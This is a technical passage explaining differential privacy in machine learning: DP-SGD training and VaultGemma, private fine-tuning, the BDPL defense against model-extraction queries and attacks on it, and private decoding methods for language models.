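McKenna and colleagues measured these tradeoffs by training versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The versions had between 4.5 million and 778 million weights and were trained at 18 levels of noise. The researchers calculated which combination of model size, batch size and number of steps gives the best result for a given budget. With about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has around 100 million weights, compared with around 10 billion without privacy.

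More computing helps only up to a limit. With 100 million people's records and $\varepsilon = 1$, a model of 114 million weights gets the best result available at about $10^{20}$ operations, and further computing adds almost nothing. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-weight model well would take data from a billion people, a loose $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and about $10^{23}$ operations. Without privacy, the same amount of computing could train a model of about 20 billion weights.

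Loosening the guarantee doesn't solve the problem either. Even at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training text to model size still looked closer to the ratio at $\varepsilon = 1$ than to the ratio for ordinary training. These are estimates, and most of them assume that the result depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size, because the researchers trained only with batches of 1,024 examples and calculated what larger batches would do.

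Google then tested the estimates by training VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD. It used the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for its Gemma 2 models (a token is a word or part of a word). The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The final error on the training text was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

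The run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and $\sigma$ of about 0.61. By the formula above, the noise in the averaged gradient had a length of about $0.04C$. Google used 2,048 of its own AI chips, and each processed 64 rounds of four sequences before every update. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight. The usual rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, although developers often exceed it for small models, which are cheaper to run.

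VaultGemma's quality is well below that of an ordinary model of its size. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
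| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe this as a gap of roughly five years. That is a fair average, but VaultGemma also scores nearly nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

Sinha and colleagues tested this protection by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

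The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a person may appear in many sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate item. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but will generally learn one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever the developer can tell which text belongs to whom. A company training on its customers' messages could tell this, but to protect each customer it would have to clip that customer's total contribution, which would leave it with far fewer protected items than sequences.

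When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and no larger one seems to have followed by October 2026. Later research has mostly made its weaknesses clearer. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone, then used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real Wikipedia article. On 231 science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles were all written after its release. The checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

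Ramesh and colleagues also examined how often a fact must appear in the training data before a model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places and trained the small version of GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. That threshold comes from a small artificial dataset, and VaultGemma has clearly learned many facts at $\varepsilon = 2$ from a far larger one. But some difficulty in learning rare facts is still expected from the definition of differential privacy. DP-SGD treats private details and rare but useful facts the same way, so it suppresses both.

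### Why noise cannot simply go on the finished weights

Training the model normally, adding noise once to the finished weights and publishing the result would take much less computation. Everything computed from those noisy weights would also be private because of the post-processing property, and an owner could add the noise to a model already in service.

The difficulty is knowing how much noise to add. The noise has to match the sensitivity of the weights, meaning the greatest distance that changing one training record could move them. For one kind of model, mathematicians can work this distance out. Kamalika Chaudhuri, Claire Monteleoni and Anand Sarwate did so in 2011 for regularized convex models, which include the logistic regression that banks use for credit scoring. Training such a model on $n$ records means finding the weights $w$ that minimize

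$$J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one record, and the second term, the regularizer, penalizes large weights. "Convex" means that the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Suppose the data are scaled so that no single record's gradient is longer than 1. Replacing one record can then change the gradient of $J$ by at most $2/n$ at any point. The regularizer makes the bowl curve upward at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so a push of $2/n$ can move the lowest point by at most

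$$\frac{2/n}{\lambda} = \frac{2}{n\lambda}$$

With 100,000 customers and $\lambda = 0.01$, no single customer can move the weights by more than 0.002. For an $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and a $\delta$ of about three in a million, a standard formula for Gaussian noise, which Abadi and colleagues quote, requires a standard deviation of five times that distance, or 0.01 per weight. For a model with 100 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.1, which will often be tolerable.

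The bank could therefore add this protection to a finished scoring model without retraining it. But training must have reached the minimum of the loss, or come close enough for the bank to allow for the remaining distance. The regularizer must also be fairly strong, because the bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The noise does not protect copies of the old weights, or answers computed from them, that have already left the bank.

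A deep network's loss function has many local minima. Replacing one record changes the first few updates very slightly, but over thousands of steps these differences can lead training to a different minimum, with very different weights. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) notes that many earlier privacy proofs depend on convexity or smoothness, so they don't apply to deep learning. Abadi and colleagues added noise during training because they lacked a useful bound on how the final weights depend on the data. Without one, an engineer adding noise to the final weights would have to assume the worst case, and that much noise would destroy the model.

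An owner can always bound how far one record could move the finished weights by shrinking the weights until their total length is at most $R$, since two such sets of weights are never more than $2R$ apart. But with $\sigma = 1$ and a billion weights, the noise needed to cover a distance of $2R$ has a length of about 63,000 times $R$, which would destroy the model. Retraining a few times with one record left out would only show how far the weights moved in those cases, while the guarantee has to hold for every possible record. DP-SGD limits each record's influence at every step and adds up the privacy loss, so it doesn't require a bound on how far the finished weights could move.

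### Private fine-tuning

Few organizations can afford to pre-train a language model with DP-SGD, so most start from a public backbone (a published model that someone else trained without differential privacy) and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own data, such as a hospital's discharge notes. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* reports that this approach is much more accurate than private training alone and sometimes nearly matches the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

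Fine-tuning is easier because the model has already been trained on the language and needs fewer examples and steps for the new task. The hospital can also freeze the backbone and train only a small set of additional weights. At a batch size of 1,000, reducing the trainable weights from a billion to 10 million cuts the length of the noise from 31.6 to about 3.2.

Private fine-tuning can still prevent a model from learning much of what it would otherwise learn from new data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. On 124 articles about AI products and related topics, the original model got 32.9% of its claims right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. With DP-SGD the figure was 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$, so the stricter setting left the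 model no better than before. These differences are small, and the one between $\varepsilon = 16$ and ordinary fine-tuning was not consistently significant.

The guarantee covers only the data used in fine-tuning. If the hospital's backbone memorized a stranger's address from a web page, the address is still there after fine-tuning, and someone with the weights can search for it. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in the information GPT-J retained about articles from its original training data, which suggests that private fine-tuning preserves both the useful information in a backbone and its secrets.

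The same limit applies to an owner who trained a model normally on private records and later wants to protect them. Fine-tuning the model with DP-SGD on those records gives them no guarantee, because the starting weights already depend on them. This is why Ramesh and colleagues used only articles that GPT-J could not have seen. If the private records were used only in fine-tuning and the owner still has the public backbone, the owner can discard the fine-tuned weights and repeat that stage with DP-SGD. This takes a small fraction of the compute needed for pre-training, but the new model has to replace the one in service.

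## Adding noise to a classifier's answers

An owner who can't afford another training run can still change the answers the service returns. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of labels such as "spam" and "not spam". Their boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) checks each query and randomly changes the answer if that answer would reveal a lot about the model to an attacker.

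The layer, BDPL, runs in the serving code and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can add differential privacy to a deployed model. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extended version, 2020) describes it as a plug-in that doesn't change the customers' interface. It only needs to run the model, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks. But it protects only labels. A service that also returns confidence scores would have to stop returning them, because BDPL does not protect against attacks that use them.

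### Why attackers look for the boundary

A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where two regions meet. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns more than $41,300. An attacker who knows that the model rejects $20,000 and approves $90,000 can ask about the midpoint, $55,000, and learn that the cutoff is lower. He then asks about $37,500 and learns that the cutoff is higher. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after 16 questions he knows the cutoff to within about a dollar.

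When inputs have more than one feature, the attacker can run the same search along the line between any two inputs that get different labels, and each search ends at a point on the boundary. If the model is linear with $d$ features, $d$ such points are generally enough to determine the whole boundary.

Queries far from the decision boundary are much less useful to an attacker. Almost any sensible lending model rejects an applicant with no income, so that answer doesn't help him tell one model from another. Zheng and colleagues argue that most ordinary queries are far from the boundary, whereas the best attacks concentrate on it. Noise near the boundary should therefore hinder attackers more than it harms customers.

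### How the layer works

The operator chooses a distance $\Delta$, and every input closer to the boundary than $\Delta$ belongs to the "boundary-sensitive zone". A neural network has no simple formula for its boundary, so the layer checks whether a query is in the zone by running the model on altered copies of it. The layer makes two copies for each feature, one with the feature raised by $\Delta$ and one with it lowered by $\Delta$. If any copy gets a different label from the query, the boundary lies between them, so the query is in the zone. The test finds every query in the zone if the operator measures distance by adding up the changes in all features and the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

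Checking whether a query is near the boundary takes up to $2d$ extra runs of the model, where $d$ is the number of input features, so a query with 113 features can take 226 runs. The layer stops as soon as one label changes, so harmless queries far from the boundary need all 226. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values and would need up to 6,144 runs. The extended version therefore tests only a sample of the altered copies.

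Outside the zone, the customer gets the model's true answer. Inside it, a two-label classifier gives the true answer with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the strictest setting that Zheng and colleagues tested, the formula gives a flip probability of about 0.465. (*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* quotes the same formula but reports 0.48.)

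The formula comes from a guarantee about pairs of answers. Suppose an attacker sends two queries from the zone and wants to know whether their true labels are the same, because if they differ, the boundary runs between them. If the true labels are the same, the noisy ones match when the layer keeps both or flips both, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If the true labels differ, the noisy ones match when the layer flips exactly one, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. The layer sets $p$ so that

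$$\frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2p(1-p)} = e^{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two answers are only 1.01 times as likely to match when the true labels are the same as when they differ, so one pair reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is. Zheng and colleagues call this property $\varepsilon$-boundary differential privacy.

Its $\varepsilon$ isn't comparable with the one in standard differential privacy. Under the standard definition, an answer that is right 53.5% of the time has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.14, not 0.01. The guarantee also assumes that two queries' labels are equally likely to be the same or different, but an attacker who sends two nearly identical queries already knows that their labels are probably the same.

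More importantly, the guarantee covers only two answers, while attackers collect thousands. It also does not limit copying outside the zone. If one in ten ordinary queries falls inside the zone, a copy that is perfect outside it and guesses at random inside it would still agree with the original on 95% of ordinary queries.

### Tests on small classifiers

BDPL's designers and the researchers who attacked it tested it in 2019 and 2020, only on small models. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with 20 hidden units to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, and another pair to predict whether an adult earns over $50,000 a year. Their attacker knew the type of model and used up to 20,000 queries to search for its decision boundary.

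With $\Delta = 1/8$ (on features scaled from −1 to 1) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, BDPL lowered the copy's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points on queries inside the zone. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of the service's answers still matched the model's own, except for the logistic regression on incomes. Zheng and colleagues also compared BDPL with a defense that flips answers at random everywhere. When the copy's overall agreement was the same under both defenses, its agreement inside the zone was 5 to 7 points lower with BDPL.

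The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise in it. Widening $\Delta$ from 1/64 to 1/8 cut agreement by up to 12 points. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.64 to 0.01 cut it by at most 4 points, even though this raises the share of flipped answers in the zone from 22% to 46.5%. One likely reason is that a model trained on many noisy labels averages out much of the noise.

The extended version handles classifiers with more than two labels. As the wrong answer, it uses the other label that the altered copies of the query get most often. It also offers a variant in which the noise fades with distance from the boundary. This variant multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the query's distance from the boundary divided by $\Delta$, so the budget is halved at half of $\Delta$ and doubled at twice $\Delta$. On logistic regression, the variant cut agreement by about 4 points more than the original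 layer did, with over 80% of answers still correct.

BDPL did much less for image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tested networks that recognize handwritten digits and small color photographs against ActiveThief, an attack that queries the model with unrelated pictures from the internet. BDPL lowered the copy's agreement with the original by 1.5 points on both networks when the attacker chose pictures at random, and by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for photographs when the attacker chose pictures close to the boundary. Over 90% of the answers honest users received were still correct, but that can mean nearly one in ten was wrong, and the defense had very little effect on the copy.

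Zheng and colleagues suspect that their test for the zone becomes unreliable when inputs have thousands of values. They suggest measuring distance inside the network instead, at a layer with fewer values. An operator could do this without retraining a deployed network, but the defense would no longer work with every kind of model.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that BDPL's protection justifies the wrong answers it gives customers. In one test, the attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90% to 97%, and BDPL canceled that gain by changing 11% of the answers. They reason that the attacker loses the value of 15,000 queries, while the user loses the value of about 1,500. But the wrong answers all go to people near the boundary. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an applicant who only just qualifies for a loan would get a nearly random decision. Lenders and hospitals can't tolerate that,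 though a spam filter probably can.

### Asking the same question many times

Suppose a service gives the right yes-or-no answer 52.5% of the time, with fresh noise each time, and an attacker asks the same question 1,080 times and takes the majority answer. On average, 567 of the answers are right, with a standard deviation of about 16.4. The majority is wrong or tied only if 540 or fewer are right, which is 27 below the average, or 1.65 standard deviations. That happens about 5% of the time.

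This is composition at work. Each answer has a standard $\varepsilon$ of only 0.1, but the more careful composition formula, with $\delta'$ again at one in a million, puts the total for 1,080 of them at about 29. The number of repeats that an attacker needs depends heavily on how noisy each answer is. For BDPL without any further protection, the figures are:

| $\varepsilon$ in BDPL | Wrong answers inside the zone | Repeats for a vote that is right 95% of the time |
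|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.5% | about 540 |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | about 50 |
| 0.64 | 22.2% | 7 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 5 |

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that averages out the noise. A linear model with $n$ features has $n+1$ unknown parameters, so the attacker prepares $n+1$ independent queries, sends each one many times, averages the answers and solves the resulting equations. Against logistic regressions protected by BDPL, the copies agreed with the originals on 61% to 67% of inputs after 1,000 queries and on 88% after 20,000.

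Later that year, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of queries the attack needs in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. Their attacker repeats a query a few times, then doubles the number of repeats until the average answer is precise enough. For nonlinear models, the attacker trains a surrogate on the averaged answers instead of solving equations. On four small datasets, the copies agreed with the protected models over 80% of the time, nearly as often as copies of unprotected models did. BDPL worked well against the first few repeats, but its effect then wore off quickly.

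These results show that fresh noise at a fixed strength fails, but they are a harsh test of BDPL. Yan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1, where five repeats are enough, while Zheng and colleagues mostly used 0.01, which requires about a hundred times as many. Yan and colleagues also don't mention that the original design has a defense against repeated queries.

### Storing answers

BDPL uses a cache to defend against repeated queries. When it randomizes an answer, it stores the result and returns it if the same query comes in again. An attacker who sends one query a thousand times gets the same noisy answer each time, so he learns nothing more by averaging. Demelius and colleagues describe the repeated-query attack as one that defeats a version of BDPL without caching.

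All accounts have to share the cache. If each customer had a separate one, an attacker with 540 accounts could ask the same question once from each and take the most common answer. A shared cache stops this however many accounts he has, but it also means that a borderline applicant who gets a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer every time he asks.

A cache that recognizes only exact repeats is also easy to get around. Instead of asking 540 times about an income of $41,000, the attacker can ask about $41,000.01, $41,000.02 and so on. The cache treats these as different questions, so each gets fresh noise, although their true label is almost certainly the same. The operator could round queries before looking them up, so that all incomes within the same $100 range share one stored answer. But then every customer in that range may get the same wrong answer, and the attacker can still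 take a majority vote across neighboring ranges, though this locates the boundary less precisely.

The zone itself can also help an attacker locate the boundary. Answers outside it are always correct and answers inside it are erratic, so an attacker who asks about many points along a line can see roughly where the erratic stretch begins and ends. If the boundary is straight, it runs through the middle of that stretch. The attacker could also ignore answers from the zone and fit his copy to the correct answers on either side. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* simulated a different kind of perturbation and used an algorithm to find the attacker's best queries. These gradually moved from the region with flipped labels to the region with correct ones.

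### Adjusting the noise to past queries

Another reply to repeated queries is to add more noise as the attacker learns more. Yan and colleagues built a monitor that estimates how much each query and its answer reveal. It measures how closely the pair resembles the model's training data, then subtracts whatever earlier queries had already revealed. The operator sets a limit $L_t$ on the total leakage $L$, and the service gives each new answer a budget proportional to

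$$\sqrt{1 - L/L_t}$$

Under this rule, the budget is still half its starting value when leakage reaches three quarters of the limit, and then falls steeply to zero. With a budget of zero, BDPL would answer queries in the zone at random, with either label equally likely.

In Yan and colleagues' tests, this kept the copy's agreement with the original between 50% and 60%, compared with over 80% under fixed noise. The service's own accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. They acknowledge that their method slows the attack but does not eliminate it, and that it works less well for models with many features. They mostly leave it to the service's design to defend against attackers who work together.

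That is a serious gap for a public service. Separate totals for each account fail for the same reason as separate caches. If the monitor keeps one total for everybody, an attacker's queries use up the budget of honest customers, who then get noisier answers. Someone who doesn't want a copy of the model could also ruin the service this way. The monitor also compares every query with the training data, so the operator must have kept that data and must make it accessible to a public-facing system.

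Li and colleagues consider it impractical to block duplicate queries and proposed a different scheme for linear and logistic regression. It sorts incoming queries into random groups and adds an unpredictable amount of noise to each group's answers. This makes the attacker's calculation harder, but with more answers he can still average out the noise if the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

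### What users lose and what attackers lose

*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* plots each pairing of a defense with an attack as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of answers that honest users receive correctly, and the vertical axis shows how often the attacker's copy agrees with the original. On the diagonal, users and attackers do equally well. A defender wants points below it, where users get good answers and attackers get poor copies.

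The paper proves that under one idealized defense, the attacker's copy is on average exactly as accurate as the answers users get. Suppose 20% of queries fall in a protected zone, and the service answers those with a fair coin toss. Users then get the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that another plausible model gives the opposite label everywhere in the zone and the same label everywhere else. The noisy answers fit both models equally well, so the attacker has to guess between them, however many queries he sends. Half the time he gets a perfect copy, and half the time he gets one that is wrong on 20% of queries, so his average accuracy is also 90%.

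The paper then plots the 2019 results for BDPL. After 1,000 queries, users got correct answers about 90% of the time, and the copies agreed with the original about 62% of the time. By 20,000 queries, both figures were close to 80%. According to the paper, this matches its theory well because the points move toward the diagonal as the attacker collects more answers.

BDPL probably does worse than this. Zheng and colleagues measured the copy's agreement on queries inside the zone, where copying is hardest, while the figure for users covers all queries. If both figures covered all queries, the attacker's share would probably be higher.

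The proof also requires a perfectly fair coin, and BDPL's coin is slightly biased toward the truth for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. An appendix to the same paper shows that if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong, an attacker with enough answers can recover the model exactly by choosing the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of them, because the true model disagrees least on average. The attack doesn't require repeated queries, so a cache doesn't stop it. An operator could use a fair coin inside the zone, but then the answers there would be useless to customers.

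Other kinds of error can hinder copying more while costing users less accuracy. In one simulation in the paper, the service's errors fell evenly on both labels, and 86% of the answers users got were correct, while the copy reached 92% agreement. In another, the errors mostly favored one label, and 98% of users' answers were correct, while the copy reached 90% agreement. The attacker's queries were also less well balanced in the second simulation, so the type of error explains only part of the difference. When the paper's algorithm chose the queries for an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, nearly every point was above the diagonal, in the attacker's favor.

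## Why the noise becomes too large for generated text

A spam filter chooses between two answers once per query, while a language model chooses every token of its reply from a vocabulary that can exceed a hundred thousand tokens. If a defense flips some of the spam filter's answers, the rest are still correct. But random tokens scattered through a reply soon make it incoherent, partly because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Larger vocabularies and longer replies both increase the noise that differential privacy requires.

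### How a language model picks a token

For each position in a reply, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token according to them, a step that Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, describe as sampling. The model then reads the text with the new token added and computes scores for the next position. If token $y$ has the score $z_y$, its probability is

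$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau)}{\sum_{w} \exp(z_w/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a token's score affects its probability. A token that scores 2 points higher than another is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but only 1.6 times as likely at 4.

Because sampling is already random, it can satisfy differential privacy without any extra noise. The link is the exponential mechanism, a general method for choosing an item privately that Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published in 2007. In the notation of *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), it picks output $y$ from data $D$ with probability proportional to

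$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon \cdot u(D, y)}{2\Delta}\right)$$

where $u$ is the score of that output and $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that changing the protected item can change any score. A language model's sampling rule has the same form, and setting the two exponents equal gives $\varepsilon = 2\Delta/\tau$ for one token.

A neural network's raw scores have no upper limit, so $\Delta$ is infinite. As *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains, engineers usually solve this by clipping the scores to a fixed range before sampling. If the range is −10 to 10 and the protected item could move a score from one end to the other, $\Delta$ is 20, and each token sampled at a temperature of 1 has an $\varepsilon$ of 40. Raising the temperature to 40 lowers $\varepsilon$ to 1, but the highest-scoring token is then at most 1.6 times as likely as the lowest-scoring one,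 so the text is close to random. Readable text at a small $\varepsilon$ is possible only if the protected item has little influence on the scores.

### Hiding the model

Model-level DP protects the model itself, and replacing one model with another can change every score. The noise this requires is easiest to calculate for randomized response, the method used in the survey program described earlier. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, about as many as in Meta's Llama 3 models. At each position, with probability $p$, the service returns the intended token, which is the one the model would have produced without the defense. Otherwise it picks one of the other 127,999 tokens at random.

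Suppose also that any token could be the intended one, depending on which model the service holds. A given token then appears with probability $p$ if the model intends it and with probability $(1-p)/127{,}999$ if the model intends a different one. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\!\left(\frac{127{,}999\; p}{1-p}\right)$$

For $p = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is about 14 per token. Adding this up over a 500-token reply gives about 7,000, and around 50 of the tokens are still random. Reducing that to one random token per reply would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 18 per token, or 9,000 in total.

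No other kind of noise does better. Suppose the service returns the intended token with probability $p$ whichever model it holds. By the definition of differential privacy, each of the other 127,999 tokens must then have a probability of at least $p e^{-\varepsilon}$, because some other candidate model would return it with probability $p$. All these probabilities together cannot exceed 1, so with $n$ tokens in the vocabulary

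$$p \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + n - 1}$$

With $n = 2$ this is the ceiling for yes/no questions from earlier. With $n = 128{,}000$ it gives:

| $\varepsilon$ for one token | Highest probability of the intended token | Total $\varepsilon$ for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0008% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 500 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 10 | 14.7% | 5,000 |
| 14 | 90.4% | 7,000 |

With a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, which would be a strong guarantee, the intended token has a probability of about 0.000008, almost what it would have in a random draw from the vocabulary.

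The more careful composition formula, which helped so much with small losses, doesn't help here. Its term $k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ alone is more than 8 billion for 500 tokens at an $\varepsilon$ of 14, so simple addition gives the better bound. The exact loss can be not much lower than that bound, as in the case of two candidate models whose intended tokens differ at every position. The service returns the intended token nine times in ten, and that token is over a million times as likely under the true model as under the other. The remaining tokens nearly always fit both models equally well, so the average loss is about 12.6 per token, or 6,300 for the reply.

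For a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the careful formula allows about four times as much privacy loss per token, 0.0082 instead of 0.002, with an extra failure probability of one in a million. But this raises the intended token's probability by less than 1%, leaving it at about 0.000008.

These figures assume that the candidate models can differ on every token, that any token in the vocabulary might be the right one, and that the customer wants exactly the token the model would have produced without noise. Real text is more predictable. Any competent model can complete "as a matter of" with "fact", and the service could take such tokens from a public model with no privacy loss. Suppose the candidate models differ on only 50 of the 500 tokens, with two plausible choices for each. Returning the right token 90% of the time then adds a privacy loss of 2.2 for each of those 50 tokens, or 110 in total.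 This is far less than 7,000, but it still allows the probability of a reply to differ between two models by a factor of more than $10^{47}$, and the next reply adds to the loss.

The customer might also accept many wordings, so the service could vary its phrasing freely. But it would still need to add noise to the choices that change the content.

### Hiding one training record

Record-level DP is easier to achieve because one record usually has little influence on what a model writes. DP-SGD can provide it but lowers the model's quality, as VaultGemma showed. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formalized the alternative, private prediction, in which the user sees the model's answers but not its weights. The guarantee covers the whole exchange for any questions an attacker asks, including ones based on earlier answers.

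Dwork and Feldman's baseline method splits the training data into separate portions, or shards, and trains an ordinary model on each. To answer a query, the service collects one vote from each model and picks an answer using a differentially private method such as the exponential mechanism. Each record is in only one shard, so it can change only one vote.

The vocabulary of 128,000 tokens shows how much this helps. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token and all choose the same one. With vote counts as the scores, the sensitivity is 1, and the mechanism picks the winner 90% of the time if

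$$e^{100\varepsilon/2} = 9 \times 127{,}999$$

which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.28 per token instead of 14. With 1,000 models it would be 0.028, and by the careful formula a 500-token reply would cost about 3.7 in total. But few owners have enough data to train a thousand good models, and the models will not agree on every token. Dwork and Feldman found that the method needs close to the least possible amount of data when accurate models nearly always agree, and much more when they often don't.

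### Mixing in random tokens

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no shards and no new training. It mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. If the model gives a token the probability $q$, the service uses

$$q' = \lambda q + \frac{1-\lambda}{|V|}$$

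where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computing, and an operator can change $\lambda$ at any time. The privacy loss over $T$ tokens is

$$\varepsilon = T \ln\!\left(\frac{1 + (|V|-1)\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

With 128,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.9$, this is again about 14 per token. The figures match because Majmudar and colleagues had no way to bound how far one training record could move the model's probabilities, so their proof allows for any two models. The method therefore also provides model-level DP, and it adds as much noise as model-level DP requires even if the owner only wants to protect single records.

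Majmudar and colleagues tested the defense on a language model with about 2 billion weights and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. They hid 15% of the tokens in 125,000 training passages and had the model fill them in. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. At an $\varepsilon$ of 60 or less, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without the defense. At 50 or less, it was about 350% higher, and they considered the model unusable.

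They also concluded that reasonable privacy was possible with little loss of quality, because quality held up well at an $\varepsilon$ of 65 and above. But an $\varepsilon$ of 65 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{28}$, so it guarantees almost no privacy. Their formula also implies that these totals cover only about five predicted tokens per passage. At $\lambda = 0.8$, a 500-token reply would have a total $\varepsilon$ of more than 6,000.

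### Combining models trained on separate shards

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduces PMixED, a method that replaces the uniform distribution with a public model. A token to which the public model assigns a high probability reveals little about the private data, and the text stays fluent even when the private models contribute nothing.

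The owner splits the private data into shards and fine-tunes a separate copy of the public model on each. Flemings and colleagues used GPT-2 and 80 shards. For each shard, they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.11% of the model. For every token, the service selects each of the 80 models with a probability of 3%, so it uses two or three on average. It mixes each selected model's probabilities with the public model's, giving the private model as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of the public model's distribution. Then it averages the mixtures and samples a token. About 9% of the time it selects no private model and samples from the public model alone.

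At $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, PMixED reached a perplexity of 31.95 on Wikipedia text. The public model alone scored 38.63 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 25.11, so PMixED kept about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Its perplexity was about one point lower than that of fine-tuning with DP-SGD. Its guarantee is also broader than DP-SGD's because it covers a whole shard, so an owner can protect all of one person's records by putting them in the same shard.

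The total $\varepsilon$ of 8 covers only 1,024 tokens, or about two 500-token replies shared among all customers. Extending the same $\varepsilon$ to 8,192 tokens raised perplexity by 1.6 points. Flemings and colleagues suggest that this query budget may be the method's biggest limitation. They also warn that storing many models and calculating the mixtures can slow the service.

PMixED needs new fine-tuning on the separate shards, so an owner can't simply add it to a model already trained on all the private records at once.

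A later version, AdaPMixED, is designed to use the privacy budget more efficiently. According to *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), it uses a noisy test to find queries on which the private and public models differ so much that the mixture could include little private information. For those queries, it samples from the public model alone, so the token adds nothing to the privacy loss.

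### Private text from prompts

The records to protect may also be in the prompt instead of the training data. A hospital might give a trained model its discharge summaries and ask for similar but fictional ones to share with researchers. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without further training, by averaging over many prompts.

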